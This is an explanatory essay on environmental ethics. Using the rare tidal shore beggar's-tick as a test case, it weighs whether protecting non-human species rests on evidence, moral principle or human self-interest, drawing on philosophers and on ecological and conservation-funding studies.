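# Does Moral Concern for Non-Human Life Rest on Evidence or on Human Self-Interest?

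## What does it mean to say that non-human life matters?

Environmental ethics is the branch of philosophy that studies how people ought to treat the rest of nature and what value the rest of nature has. Much of it concerns the reasons for protecting other living things. Most people would agree that it is wrong to torment a dog, and many would add that it is wrong to let a species die out through carelessness, but they give different reasons. Some point out that other living things feed, heal and please people, and some that many animals can suffer. Some think a species, or the whole variety of life, is worth keeping whether or not anyone benefits. These reasons justify protecting different things, which is easiest to see in a case where some of them don't apply.

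The tidal shore beggar's-tick (*Bidens bidentoides*) is such a case. It is an annual herb of the daisy family, at most about a metre tall, with barbed seeds that hook into fur and feathers. According to the Pennsylvania Natural Heritage Program's *Swamp Beggar-ticks* (another common name for the plant), it grows on tidal marshes, mudflats and shores from New York south into Maryland, and tends to root on driftwood, old piers and boat docks. Holmes Rolston III, one of the founders of environmental ethics, discussed it in *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995). He observed that its relatives are a nuisance through much of the United States, that it looks much like them, and that it is becoming rarer. He doubted that it had any use, and wrote that so far as humans are concerned, its extinction "might be good riddance".

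The plant's conservation status varies by place. Pennsylvania, at the edge of its range, classes it as endangered, but across the whole range its rank lies between "vulnerable" and "apparently secure". The New York Flora Atlas' *Bidens* puts it in the middle of a five-step scale, and according to the New Jersey Natural Heritage Program's *Estuary Beggar-Ticks* (2018), it is on neither the state nor the federal list of protected plants. Its seeds, unlike those of its relatives, travel only short distances within the tidal zone, so the plant may not return to a bank from which it has vanished.

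### Value and standing

Something has instrumental value when it is good as a means to something else, as medicine is, or a wild plant from which people make medicine. It can be useful to animals as well as people. *Environmental Ethics* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of fruit, which has instrumental value for the bats that eat it. People often ask about this kind of value as if there were no other. Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* describes Edwin Pister, a California fisheries biologist who fought for the Devil's Hole pupfish, a desert species, and won in the US Supreme Court. His own colleagues kept asking him what good the fish was. Rolston guesses that the beggar's-tick is no good for anything, because it is probably not a source of drugs or crops and its loss would probably not damage an ecosystem that people depend on. He concedes that botanists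 have tested relatively few plants for usefulness, so he could be wrong.

Something with intrinsic value is valuable for its own sake, so it is worth protecting even if it stops being useful. Most people think of persons this way. A teacher is useful to her pupils, but she still has worth after she retires.

The definition leaves open whether intrinsic value depends on someone doing the valuing. Suppose a botanist values the beggar's-tick for its own sake, not for its uses. For the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, that is enough to give the plant intrinsic value, even though humans are the source of that value. Rolston thinks that species had value before there were any botanists and would keep it if people disappeared. Whether anything has this stronger, mind-independent value is a hard question. Batavia and Nelson (2017), in *For goodness sake! What is intrinsic value and why should we care?*,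 warn that even if only humans do the valuing, it does not follow that only humans have value. That inference resembles concluding that people are selfish because they see the world through their own eyes.

A being has moral standing (many philosophers write "moral status") if people can wrong it, so that they owe duties to it and not merely to others concerning it. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) compares a person with a painting. There may be a duty not to destroy either, but part of the reason not to destroy the person is the person's own sake, whereas the reason not to destroy the painting lies wholly with the people who care about it. The bioethics chapter *Moral Status* defines the term similarly: X has moral standing if and only if moral agents have obligations regarding their treatment of X, and have them for X's sake.

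A painting may have intrinsic value. Someone who keeps a picture for what it is, and would keep it even if its price fell to nothing, treats it as an end, and many people think this is the right attitude to a good picture. *Artworks are Not Valuable for Their Own Sake* argues, however, that if a work's value comes from the worth of the experience it offers, the work is not valuable for its own sake. But even people who love a picture do not conclude that a vandal has wronged the picture itself, because nothing can go well or badly for a canvas. For this reason, many philosophers tie moral standing to interests, meaning a stake in how things go.

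A person could accept that the beggar's-tick is worth keeping for its own sake but deny that whoever destroys the beggar's-tick wrongs it. Rolston's position falls a little awkwardly between these two claims, because he writes of duties *to* species but grants that it sounds odd to credit a species with rights or moral standing.

### Who or what counts

Four positions recur in disputes about which things matter for their own sake. They differ on whether a single beggar's-tick plant, a single mouse, or a species of mouse matters in this way.

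For an anthropocentrist, only human beings, or human interests, matter for their own sake. A plant matters if somebody wants it. A mouse may get decent treatment, but only for the sake of people. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought that cruelty to a dog could harden a person towards other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that treating a being well for the sake of others does not amount to recognising its moral standing. A species of mouse might therefore be very important if laboratories needed it, but it would have no importance if it were useless to people. Some philosophers also use "anthropocentrism" for a milder position, which gives other creatures some weight of their own but so little that human interests nearly always win.

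Sentientists hold that only sentient beings, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad to them, matter for their own sake. A mouse qualifies. Peter Singer, the best-known defender of this view, holds that similar interests deserve similar weight, whoever has them. He might save an elephant over a mouse, but, as Sebo explains, only because the elephant can suffer more, not because elephant suffering ranks higher. Giving similar interests different weight because of species is speciesism, a word Singer uses as an accusation but which can also be plain description. The beggar's-tick, which as far as anyone knows feels nothing, matters only where its loss would affect something that does feel. The same is true of the mouse's species, since only individual mice have feelings. A sentientist therefore has the same reason to spare a mouse of the rarest kind as to spare a house mouse.

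Biocentrists think this is too narrow. Paul Taylor, who gave the view its most familiar form, argued that every organism is a centre of life with a good of its own. The beggar's-tick can thrive or wither even if it feels neither, and dumping dredging spoil on its mudflat is bad for it. Each plant therefore has moral standing and, on Taylor's account, the same inherent worth as the mouse. Perhaps surprisingly, biocentrism gives no special weight to rarity. A species of mouse is not an organism, so it has no standing of its own, and a rare beggar's-tick has no greater claim than a common one.

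Rarity matters in ecocentrism, the view that wholes such as species and ecosystems matter for their own sake. Every beggar's-tick plant dies within the year and others replace it. But when the last one dies without seed, its lineage ends, along with whatever it might have become, and Rolston thinks this is a different kind of loss from the death of one plant. Ecocentrists therefore care about the beggar's-tick and the mouse as species, and see a single mouse mainly as a member of its species. How much individuals matter in their own right is disputed. In 1980 Callicott held that individuals have value only through their contribution to the community of living things, but he gave up this view after critics pointed out what it implied for individual human beings.

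Many people combine these views. Sebo describes pluralist theories in which sentient beings have one set of claims, living things another, and perhaps some collectives a third.

### Individuals, species and variety

"Protecting biodiversity" can mean protecting individual organisms, species or variety. An individual beggar's-tick plant lives for one season. Its species is the line of such plants from year to year, though what makes a line a species is disputed. Variety is how many kinds a collection contains and how much they differ. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022), a survey of theories about what besides human beings has intrinsic value, treats life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity and aesthetic quality as separate candidates, and a person can accept one without accepting another.

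Valuing a species can be very different from valuing the variety of life, as the weed shows. The New York Flora Atlas counts fifteen kinds of *Bidens* in the state. If the tidal one vanished, someone who cared about that species would lose all of it, but someone who cared only about variety of form would lose rather little, because fourteen kinds would remain and it looks much like its relatives. People can also raise the variety of a place without helping the species already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity Preservation* notes that adding a farming system to a desert increases local diversity. It is also not obvious that variety is good in itself. The argument in that entry needs two premises, that every form of life is good in itself and that a world with more kinds of good things is better than a world with fewer. Someone who finds the second plausible but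 doubts the first has no reason yet to value the variety of life for its own sake.

### What moves people, and what would justify them

The claim that concern for other life "rests on" self-interest may be about motive or about justification. Motive is what in fact leads people to care, which psychologists and historians can investigate. Justification is what would make caring the right response. A landowner might spare a riverbank out of vanity, and the riverbank might still deserve to be spared. A position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels cynical anthropocentrism deliberately separates motive from justification. Its defenders hold that only human interests justify conservation, but that people may look after nature better if they believe it matters for its own sake. Because human interests depend on nature, there is a human-centred reason to encourage that belief. For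 this to work, defenders may have to hide the reason from others and even from themselves.

Some conservationists confuse motive with justification when they drop talk of intrinsic value because, they say, it fails to win public support. Batavia and Nelson doubt that it fails, and reply that even if it does, this is a finding about persuasion and doesn't settle whether the claim of intrinsic value is correct. They imagine a man named Basil who thinks a certain species of liverwort is good for its own sake. An economist can ask how much Basil would pay to keep the liverworts in existence, but his answer only puts a price on satisfying his wish and doesn't show whether he is right about liverworts. When Rolston calls the human-centred case for saving species "self-serving", he is criticising the justification offered, whatever the private feelings of those who offer it.

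### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose that a survey establishes beyond doubt that the beggar's-tick survives on one last mudflat, and that dredging would destroy it. It does not yet follow that nobody should dredge. A person could accept every word of the survey, shrug, and have made no mistake of fact or logic. This is the gap between "is" and "ought", which philosophers usually trace to David Hume: premises that only describe do not entail a conclusion that prescribes. Rolston reports the common charge that anyone who argues straight from description to duty commits the "naturalistic fallacy". (G. E. Moore, who coined that phrase, had something narrower in mind, the attempt to define goodness in natural terms.)

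A moral principle closes the gap, whether or not the arguer states it. Most arguments for protecting non-human life have this form:

- Fact: dredging the mudflat would wipe out the beggar's-tick.
- Principle: it is wrong to wipe out a species without a weighty reason.
- Conclusion: it is wrong to dredge the mudflat without a weighty reason.

The argument about mice has the same form. Mice can suffer, it is wrong to cause suffering needlessly, and so it is wrong to make mice suffer needlessly. People often leave out the moral principle because it seems too obvious to mention, and the conclusion then seems to follow from biology alone. Critics of biocentrism make this point. Even HIV may have a good of its own in the biologist's sense, but nobody takes that as a reason to help it thrive. Moving from "this organism has a good" to a moral conclusion requires the further premise "its good ought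 to count", which is the part in dispute. Rolston holds that species themselves have value, so anyone who understands what a species is has already met something with a moral claim on them. If he is right, no further premise is needed, but a person who was unmoved by the survey will not grant him that.

Evidence bears most plainly on the factual premise in an argument of this form. Botanists' counts already qualify Rolston's example, since the weed is better described as endangered in Pennsylvania than across its range. Further research might also find a use for it. For the mouse, researchers look at behaviour, the nervous system and what feelings might have evolved to do. *Moral Status* cites a finding that fish show signs of pain when researchers apply a noxious chemical to their lips, and fewer signs after morphine.

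It is much less clear whether evidence can bear on the principle, since no instrument can measure wrongness. A principle can still lose support, for instance when it gives an unacceptable answer in an imagined case, such as the famous one in which the last person on Earth sets about destroying every other living thing. It can also lose support when something unrelated to its truth turns out to explain its popularity. Sebo offers a modest argument of the second kind. People have repeatedly drawn the boundary of moral concern to exclude those unlike themselves, so an intuition that favours a trait humans happen to have deserves a little suspicion.

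### How the question took its modern form

The American forester Aldo Leopold prompted much of this discussion with *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), in which he proposed a "land ethic". He wrote that an action is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the ...". Leopold gave no systematic theory to support the idea. Philosophers in the United States, Australia and Norway began developing one at about the same time in the early 1970s.

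In 1972 the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that trees and other natural objects should have standing in court, as corporations do. Joel Feinberg objected in 1974 that only things with interests can have legal or moral standing. In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley accused Western ethics of "human chauvinism", and the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss contrasted a "shallow" ecology, which served the health and affluence of people in rich countries, with a "deep" one that valued all living things in their own right. John Passmore was sceptical of these efforts and argued in 1974 that a lasting change in attitudes would have to grow out of traditions people already had. Rolston first defended a duty to species in 1975, arguing that it would be wrong to exterminate a rare butterfly to raise the price of specimens that collectors already own.

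In the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the US Congress credited species with aesthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational and scientific value. It left economic value off the list, as Rolston points out, and did not mention intrinsic value there either. In the preamble to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the parties declare themselves conscious "of the intrinsic value of biological diversity" and of nine other kinds of value that belong to biological diversity "and its components". The drafters did not define intrinsic value, and they ascribed it only to diversity itself. They credited its components, such as a single species of beggar's-tick, only with the other nine kinds of value.

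## How many species would human self-interest save?

Most of the other nine kinds of value in the Convention's preamble, such as economic, recreational and scientific value, are values to people. An anthropocentrist can accept all of these and be a keen conservationist. They would protect wheat, its wild relatives and many insects, but it is less clear whether they would protect the beggar's-tick.

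Economists sort the benefits people get from nature into several kinds. In *Toward a relational biodiversity economics*, these include direct use, such as cutting timber, and indirect use, such as flood regulation by ecosystems. Option value is the value of keeping possible future benefits available, and "nonuse" value is the value people place on maintaining nature for others, including other species. Nonuse value doesn't belong in a test of self-interest. Basil's wish to keep his liverworts in existence would add to an economist's total, but he isn't seeking a benefit for himself.

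### Food, medicine and knowledge

Direct use gives people strong reasons to protect some species, as Rolston grants, though he thinks such reasons are not enough. Breeders get new genes from the wild relatives of crops, so losing those wild plants leaves crops vulnerable. Breeders keep needing new genes even after they have a good variety, because pests evolve too. In a 1980 interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Why is a butterfly like a steel rivet?*, the population biologist Paul Ehrlich put the average life of a new wheat strain in the West at five to six years. Species are also a source of knowledge, and Rolston compares destroying them to tearing pages out of an unread book.

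However, a use protects a species only as long as nothing else supplies the same benefit more cheaply. Once chemists can synthesise a drug, the drug is no longer a reason to protect the plant that first yielded it. Maier's *What's So Good About Biodiversity?* attacks the usual arguments for biodiversity, although Maier is an environmentalist. The ecologist Mark Vellend, who reviewed the book, presses this point in a passage that appears in Ernstson (2014), *Review of book on "What's so Good About Biodiversity?"*. He asks why someone whose objective is food should not accept other means of producing it, even if they protect no biodiversity. He also asks why someone whose objective is local variety should not import exotic species or engineer new ones.

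### Rivets and redundancy

Ehrlich's own argument was about indirect use. He and his wife Anne made it famous as a fable about an aeroplane, which he told to the Monitor's reporter. A passenger walking out to a jet sees a man on a ladder prying rivets out of the wing. The airline pays the man two dollars for each rivet and sells it for three. He isn't worried, because he has already taken out hundreds and these planes have "a lot of redundancy". The passenger refuses to board, since the plane might fly for another ten years with fifty rivets missing or might lose its wing in a storm an hour after take-off.

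Ehrlich conceded that nobody could prove that losing the snail darter, a small fish whose protection had delayed a dam, would make an ecosystem collapse, just as nobody could prove that losing one particular rivet would break an airplane's wing. He thought the argument had to be about cumulative losses.

In 1992 the ecologist Brian Walker advised conservationists to prioritise how whole ecosystems function and to abandon programmes for restoring "redundant" species, those whose role other species also fill. ConservationBytes' *Classics* (2009) summarises this advice and the main worry about it, which is that redundancy is very hard to establish. Abandoning the wrong species could set off a chain of extinctions, because a parasite dies out with its host and a plant may die out with its only pollinator. Redundancy can also be useful. Two grasses may fill the same role in an ordinary year, but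 one may cope better with drought.

Ecologists can test part of this question by sowing plots with different numbers of species, or surveying places where the number already differs, and measuring something such as plant growth or water quality. If all species contribute about equally, the measurement rises in a straight line with the number of species. If many are redundant, it rises steeply at first and then flattens.

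The largest collection of such results is in Moffett, Gayford and colleagues (2026), *Biodiversity safeguards ecosystem services and functions worldwide*. They pooled 1,959 datasets from 423 studies, with slightly more field observations than experiments, and sorted them into 23 kinds of ecosystem function or service. A flattening curve best fitted thirteen kinds, and a straight line best fitted about ten, including pollination and water quality. Where the curve flattened, further species typically added little beyond about 4 species in fresh water, 14 on land and 23 in the sea, though these figures varied widely. Moffett and colleagues suspect that ecologists have overestimated redundancy, which would support the Ehrlichs' argument.

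Carbon storage in the ocean was very strongly correlated with diversity (about 0.9, though from only seven datasets), while protection from natural hazards hardly changed with it. Moffett and colleagues explain that one or two shrub species may hold a sand dune together, and adding more does not make it a better barrier. For most of the 23 kinds, species number accounted for less than 40% of the variation in results.

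These figures understate the number of species that people need across a country, because they describe small plots, with a median size of one square metre, and different places need different species. But the difference in scale also weakens the case for conservation, because a plot can keep its fourteen species while hundreds die out worldwide, if common plants replace the rare ones.

Another difficulty is that extinction is not random and tends to take rare species first. *Biodiversity loss disrupts seasonal carbon dynamics in a species‐rich temperate grassland* explains that most of the evidence for a benefit comes from experiments in which researchers assemble communities at random, and that field observations are often less conclusive. However, Moffett and colleagues found slightly stronger effects in the observational studies, which limits this criticism. A straight line on the graph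 is evidence that an average species contributes something, but a rare one may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many endangered species are already marginal to their ecosystems, and that people get much of what they want from simple systems, such as farmland and the salt marshes that filter water. A tidal marsh would presumably still filter water without the beggar's-tick.

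### Which bees pollinate crops?

To find out whether rare species matter to people, researchers have to identify which species provide the benefits. Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues did this for wild bees in *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument for wild pollinator conservation* (2015). They combined 90 studies in which observers had identified the species of bees on the flowers, covering twenty crops in 1,394 fields on five continents. They used the number of visits to measure pollination, after checking on four crops that bees that visit more also deliver more pollen in total.

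Wild bees were worth an average of $3,251 per hectare to farmers, about as much as managed honeybees, but a few species provided most of that value. The observers caught 785 species, roughly an eighth of those known from the same states and countries. Only 2% of the known species, or around 125 of some 6,200 by these figures, made up 5% or more of the visits in at least one study. These species accounted for almost 80% of all visits.

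Threatened bees contributed almost nothing to crop pollination. In Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which have official lists of threatened bees, an average of 44% of bee species are threatened, but these species made up 0.3% of the individual bees on crops. The useful bees were common ones that survive intensive farming. They were also easy to help. Across the studies of conservation measures on farmland, such as sowing wildflowers, their numbers roughly tripled. Kleijn and colleagues expect such measures to do little for threatened bees, because most no longer live nearby.

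Self-interest could still justify protecting a minor bee, because it may become important later. Kleijn and colleagues take this possibility seriously because a typical species' best contribution was sixteen times its average, so a bee that hardly matters in one field or year can matter a lot in another. But many bees feed only on particular wild plants and are unlikely to visit a crop however conditions change, so this argument does not apply to them. Kleijn and colleagues conclude that conservationists need moral arguments as well, which people already act on when they care for the elderly or preserve historic buildings.

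Three years later, some of the same researchers found evidence on the other side. In *Species turnover promotes the importance of bee diversity for crop pollination at regional scales*, Winfree, Reilly and colleagues studied wild bees at 48 watermelon, blueberry and cranberry fields in the eastern United States. They counted the pollen grains each kind of bee delivered and calculated how many species it would take to give every field half the average level of pollination. One field needed between five and six species, but all 48 together needed 55. Raising the target to three-quarters of the average raised the number to 79, most of the species they had observed.

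Much of the disagreement comes from what the two groups counted. If a common bumblebee makes nearly all the visits at nine farms, and a scarcer mining bee makes nearly all of them at a tenth, the bumblebee makes about 90% of the visits in the region. A planner who looks only at that total could overlook the mining bee, even though the tenth farm depends on it. Winfree and colleagues require every farm to have enough visits, which seems the better test of what farmers need, and this brings in some fairly rare species. But they sampled bees on crop flowers, so their result doesn't show that farmers need bees that never visit crops. Their study therefore weakens Kleijn and colleagues' claim that few bee species are useful more than it weakens the claim that protecting only useful bees would leave many species unprotected.

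Pollinator diversity matters over time as well as from place to place. *Wild insect diversity increases inter-annual stability in global crop pollinator communities* pooled 43 studies from six continents and found that more diverse pollinator communities fluctuated less from year to year, although the three most dominant species drove most of the change in numbers.

Self-interest can justify spending a lot of money on protecting wild pollinators. *The economic, agricultural, and food security repercussions of a wild pollinator collapse in Europe* uses an economic model to estimate that such a collapse would cost the European Union €12.4 billion. Avoiding that loss could justify spending €633 per hectare each year on a fifth of Europe's arable land, which is close to what Germany pays farmers on average for wildflower strips. But the article also warns that many such measures help only the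 pollinators that frequent fields, and that protecting endangered species may cost more than the services they provide are worth. Spending justified by self-interest would therefore save few rare bees.

### The argument from ignorance

Defenders of conservation often say that people should save species with no known use because nobody knows what they might be good for. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober attacked this in 1986 as an "argument from ignorance". According to Karkathar's *The Value of Biodiversity*, Sober put his objection as "Out of nothing, nothing comes". If people know nothing about a species, they have no more reason to expect a cure from it than a new pest, so their ignorance gives them no reason either to keep it or to let it go.

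Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, replied that this misdescribes the argument, which is really one from probability. This seems right, because people are rarely completely ignorant. They know that plants have yielded medicines before, sometimes unexpectedly. Loggers in the American north-west treated the Pacific yew as waste before chemists found a cancer drug in its bark. Sometimes people also know something about a particular species. Callicott mentions that the Devil's Hole pupfish can live in water several times saltier than the sea, so studying its kidneys might help doctors understand renal disease. Nobody has noticed anything comparable about the beggar's-tick, but its chance of being useful is still above zero.

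Once the argument is about probability, though, someone has to do the sum, and it may come out the wrong way. Suppose that an obscure plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance of yielding a benefit worth $1 billion, and that rescuing it would cost $1 million. The expected benefit, which is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability, is

$1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $100,000.

The rescue costs ten times its expected benefit of $100,000. To break even, the chance of the benefit would have to be 1 in 1,000, or the benefit $10 billion. If the benefit arrived only in fifty years, discounting at 3% a year would reduce the $100,000 to about $23,000 today.

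All these figures are invented. Nobody can tell whether the true chance for a given weed is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the decision depends on which it is. Sober's objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, as a doubt about where the probabilities come from.

### What changes when a loss is permanent

The calculation is for a single decision, made now, about whether to rescue a species. But a planner who saves the species can change course later, which is impossible after extinction. Economists call the advantage of keeping that choice open "option value," and W. Michael Hanemann brought the idea to conservationists in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biodiversity* (1988).

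Suppose that freezing the plant's seeds and testing them thoroughly costs $50,000, and that the other $950,000 is needed only if the tests find something. The planner is certain to spend the first amount and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of spending the second, so the expected cost is $50,095, while the expected benefit is still $100,000. The chances and the full price of the rescue have not changed, but the first step is now worth taking because the planner can see the test results before paying for the rest.

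This reasoning helps the conservationist, but only to a limited extent. It supports research and cheap holding measures, and only for species that have a cheap measure available. Freezing can preserve seeds, for example, but is not much use for pupfish. If the tests find nothing, the same reasoning supports stopping.

Some species turn out to have unexpected uses. *Conserving avian evolutionary history can effectively safeguard future benefits for people* gives the example of birds that raise coffee yields by eating insect pests. People who don't know which species they will need have reason to keep a variety, and this option value was an early reason for caring about biodiversity as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity* warns that planners now risk neglecting option value if they think mainly about the services that particular places provide.

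### Many losses at once

Ehrlich's complaint about arguing "rivet by rivet" also applies to the arithmetic. Adding up species doesn't help, because ten thousand plants like the one above would cost $10 billion to rescue individually, for an expected benefit of $1 billion, which is the same ratio as for one plant.

Two things do help. Species often share the cost of their protection. If a $1 million reserve saves fifty such plants together, the expected benefit is $5 million, and ten plants would be enough to break even. (The beggar's-tick might survive in this way, as a free passenger on a marsh that people keep for other reasons.)

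Species can also substitute for one another. If five plants all make the same compound, worth $1 billion to medicine, losing any one of them costs nothing because four remain. A planner who judged each loss separately, always assuming that the others were safe, would approve all five and lose the whole $1 billion. This is the strongest part of the rivet argument, and it doesn't depend on ecosystems resembling aeroplanes. It shows that people should set a policy for many species together, but not that the policy should save every one, since in this case two or three would be enough.

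Sober considered the related claim that small losses lead down a slope to disaster. According to Karkathar, he objected that the image of a slope does not show how close the edge is. If each surviving species becomes more important as others disappear, that growing importance is a reason to protect it even without the slope argument.

Sober also uses an aeroplane analogy. People who fly know that the plane might crash, and they accept "a small chance of a great disaster" in return for a modest benefit that is very likely. His passenger boards and Ehrlich's does not, and both are sensible because they face different odds. Ehrlich assumes in his fable that enough rivets are missing to make the risk intolerable, which an ecologist would need to show. However, people can't leave the Earth the way a passenger can decline to fly, and most of those who would suffer if an ecosystem collapsed are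 not the people who profited from damaging it.

Some of the people who would benefit from saving species are not yet born. The "non-identity problem", which Derek Parfit made famous, is that today's policies seem unable to harm distant generations, because different policies would lead to different people being born. Parfit answered that it is still worse if the people who come to live are worse off than those who could have lived instead. Attfield uses this answer to support preserving species for the sake of future people, whoever they turn out to be. This argument does not require that a species matter in itself.

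### The convergence hypothesis

The philosopher Bryan Norton thought that human interests, understood broadly, would justify nearly everything environmentalists want. His convergence hypothesis, defended in *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), is that policies serving the full range of human values over the long run will match policies chosen for nature's own sake. A duck hunter, a water company and an ecocentrist may all vote to keep the same marsh, and if this is typical, they needn't settle their philosophical differences before acting together. The hypothesis isn't about prices, and Norton had argued in 1988, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that cost-benefit analysis based on human interests alone does not support biodiversity.

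Norton could say both things because he did not take people's existing preferences as fixed. He distinguished felt preferences, which are whatever a person happens to want, from considered preferences, which survive reflection in light of a sound view of the world. Contact with nature can change felt preferences into considered ones. Someone who sees a marsh as a place to dump rubble might spend a spring there with a patient botanist and come away wanting different things, and perhaps fewer of them. Norton called this transformative value. It is still value to people, but it doesn't come from satisfying a want they already had.

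The bee studies count against convergence if human interests mean crop production. Norton could reply that farmers also want a countryside with rare bees in it, but that reply risks making the hypothesis empty. If "human interests" includes the wish that every species should survive, then saving every species serves human interests by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. If it excludes that wish, the hypothesis is testable, and the beggar's-tick looks like a counterexample. Norton needs a definition between these two, and it is not obvious what it should include.

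To claim that the marsh has transformative value, Norton needs a standard for what improves people's preferences, because a casino changes them too. Rolston would say that people become better by learning to appreciate something that was already worth appreciating, but Norton doesn't want that standard. It is also unclear how many species the process requires. A person can learn humility from one good marsh, and few people will ever see the beggar's-tick, let alone notice that it differs from its relatives.

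In *Defending Biodiversity* (2017), the ecologist Jonathan Newman and the philosophers Gary Varner and Stefan Linquist examined the usual instrumental arguments and doubted that they justify as much conservation as environmentalists want. Maier goes further and thinks the goals of conservation biology and of the world's largest conservation organisations are badly conceived. The evidence on bees and plots fits the more moderate doubt better. Usefulness clearly justifies protecting many species and a good deal of land, and it justifies more when planners consider losses together, but it falls well short of justifying protection for every rare species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares protecting nature for its usefulness to a government caring for its citizens' health only because healthy people raise national income. Such a government would protect most people most of the time,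 but would be unlikely to do much for those too old or weak to work.

A less human-centred ethic wouldn't necessarily do better. Norton, and later Newman, Varner and Linquist, argued that positions like Leopold's support preserving biodiversity no better than an enlightened anthropocentrism does. If a marsh would be just as stable without the beggar's-tick, and just as beautiful to most visitors, an ecocentrist who relies on Leopold's test of integrity, stability and beauty has to explain how losing the plant would reduce the marsh's integrity.

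## Is caring about other species disguised self-interest?

People spend money on creatures that are of no use to them. Two kinds of critics still see self-interest behind conservation, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

Sceptics hold that conservation serves people's tastes, because they pay to keep the animals they like, and relieves their guilt about species they nearly destroyed. The biologist Alexander Pyron argued in The Washington Post in 2017 that saving a species people have harmed but do not depend on does little except relieve their guilt. He thought the only good reason to conserve biodiversity was to secure a stable future for human beings.

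Rolston calls this human-centred case for saving species "submoral and fundamentally exploitive and self-serving, even if subtly so". The sceptic thinks conservationists' motives are less noble than they claim. Rolston's objection is that many of them appeal to human interests when they could give a better reason.

Spending figures and surveys can test the sceptic's claim insofar as it is about what motivates people, but Rolston's claim about what would justify saving species needs argument.

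### Where the money goes

Guenard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, analysed about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years and compared the funded species with official assessments of which species are in danger. The University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) puts the total funding at $1.93 billion, from 37 governments and non-governmental organisations. Vertebrates received 82.9% of it, and plants and invertebrates 6.6% each, according to Asian Scientist's *Charisma Counts In Biodiversity Conservation* (2025). Only about 6% of threatened species received any money, while 29% of the money went to species classed as "least concern".

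The money was just as uneven among the vertebrates. The seven species of marine turtle received 87% of the funding for reptiles, although more than a thousand lizard and snake species are threatened. *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation* (Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that 86% of the money for mammals went to primates, carnivores, whales and dolphins, elephants, and rhinoceroses, which together make up about a third of threatened mammals. Research on elephants alone received more than $73.5 million, more than all 12,000 reptile species combined.

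Popularity seems to influence even public agencies that have official priorities. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* describes Bellon's finding that a threatened species' popularity on the internet affected its US federal funding more than its place in the government's own priority ranking did.

These figures are hard to explain by ordinary self-interest. A funder who wanted services from nature would spend heavily on pollinators and the wild relatives of crops, and would hesitate to fund elephants, which trample farmland. Taste explains the pattern much better, and Benoit Guénard blames the "charisma" of certain species. But affection for big animals is probably not the whole explanation. Biologists have assessed the extinction risk of every known bird but of fewer than 1% of described insects, so a funder who follows the official list will mostly find vertebrates on it. Hughes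 and colleagues also point out that grant panels may include too many past grant winners. *Drivers of Taxonomic Bias in Ecology and Evolution*, a survey of researchers who study animal behaviour, found that reasoning and circumstances, as well as emotion, influence which animals they work on. The funding figures cover projects aimed at species, so they probably miss much of the money that governments spend on reserves, which protect mosses and beetles too.

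Even if taste explains all of it, a bias towards large or familiar animals is not the same as selfishness. A donor might give money to protect sea turtles because she finds them beautiful, and never think about land snails. Her taste explains why she chose turtles, but it doesn't show that she gives for her own benefit. Similarly, a man whose sister died of leukaemia may give to leukaemia research and nothing to malaria research, and people might call him partial, but hardly selfish.

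The donor may well be treating the snails unfairly, and Guenard and colleagues say something close to this when they ask for money to be allocated according to need. But that criticism does not help the sceptic, because it assumes that people ought to protect species whether or not they find them attractive, which the sceptic denies.

One way to find out what the donor wants is to ask what would satisfy her. If she wants the pleasure that turtles give her, a good film or a well-stocked aquarium would satisfy her, and the extinction of wild turtles wouldn't matter to her as long as she didn't know about it. If she wants turtles to go on living, the film and the aquarium wouldn't satisfy her. We can't tell these two donors apart from the funding data, because both give the same amount.

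### How empathy falls with evolutionary distance

The preference for turtles over snails may belong to a wider pattern. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, measured how people's feelings about a species vary with the time since its ancestors and ours separated. This is about 6.7 million years for chimpanzees and 1.5 billion for plants. The researchers chose 52 species large enough to see, including humans, four plants and a fungus, and collected four photographs of each. They excluded domestic animals, which people have bred to suit themselves, and young animals, which attract extra sympathy.

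In late 2018, 3,509 volunteers took an online test, and the researchers kept the results of 2,347, all adults of European nationality. Each volunteer saw 22 pairs of unlabeled photographs. To measure empathy, the researchers asked about half of the volunteers to choose the creature whose feelings they could better understand. To measure compassion, they asked the others which creature they would save first if both were in danger of death.

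A species' score is the share of its pairings in which people chose it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.91 down to 0.12. They fell as evolutionary distance from humans increased over roughly the first 600 million years, then levelled off, so that people felt about as remote from a jellyfish as from a plant. Starfish and scallops, which have no obvious front and back, scored as low as creatures much less closely related to us. Compassion scores followed a similar but looser curve, and the two scores correlated at 0.87.

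People were less willing to save the tick than its distance from us would predict, and more willing to save the great white shark and the oak. They felt about as little empathy for the oak as for other plants, since it is hard to imagine what an oak feels, but they still wanted to spare it.

Miralles and colleagues think that features resembling our own, such as a head and a recognisable front end, trigger responses we normally have to other people. This is plausible, but neither measure shows that the concern is selfish. The empathy question is about understanding, and people are surely right that they understand a chimpanzee better than an oak. For the compassion question, volunteers had to choose one creature even if they would gladly have saved both, and they gained nothing by choosing a chimpanzee in a photograph.

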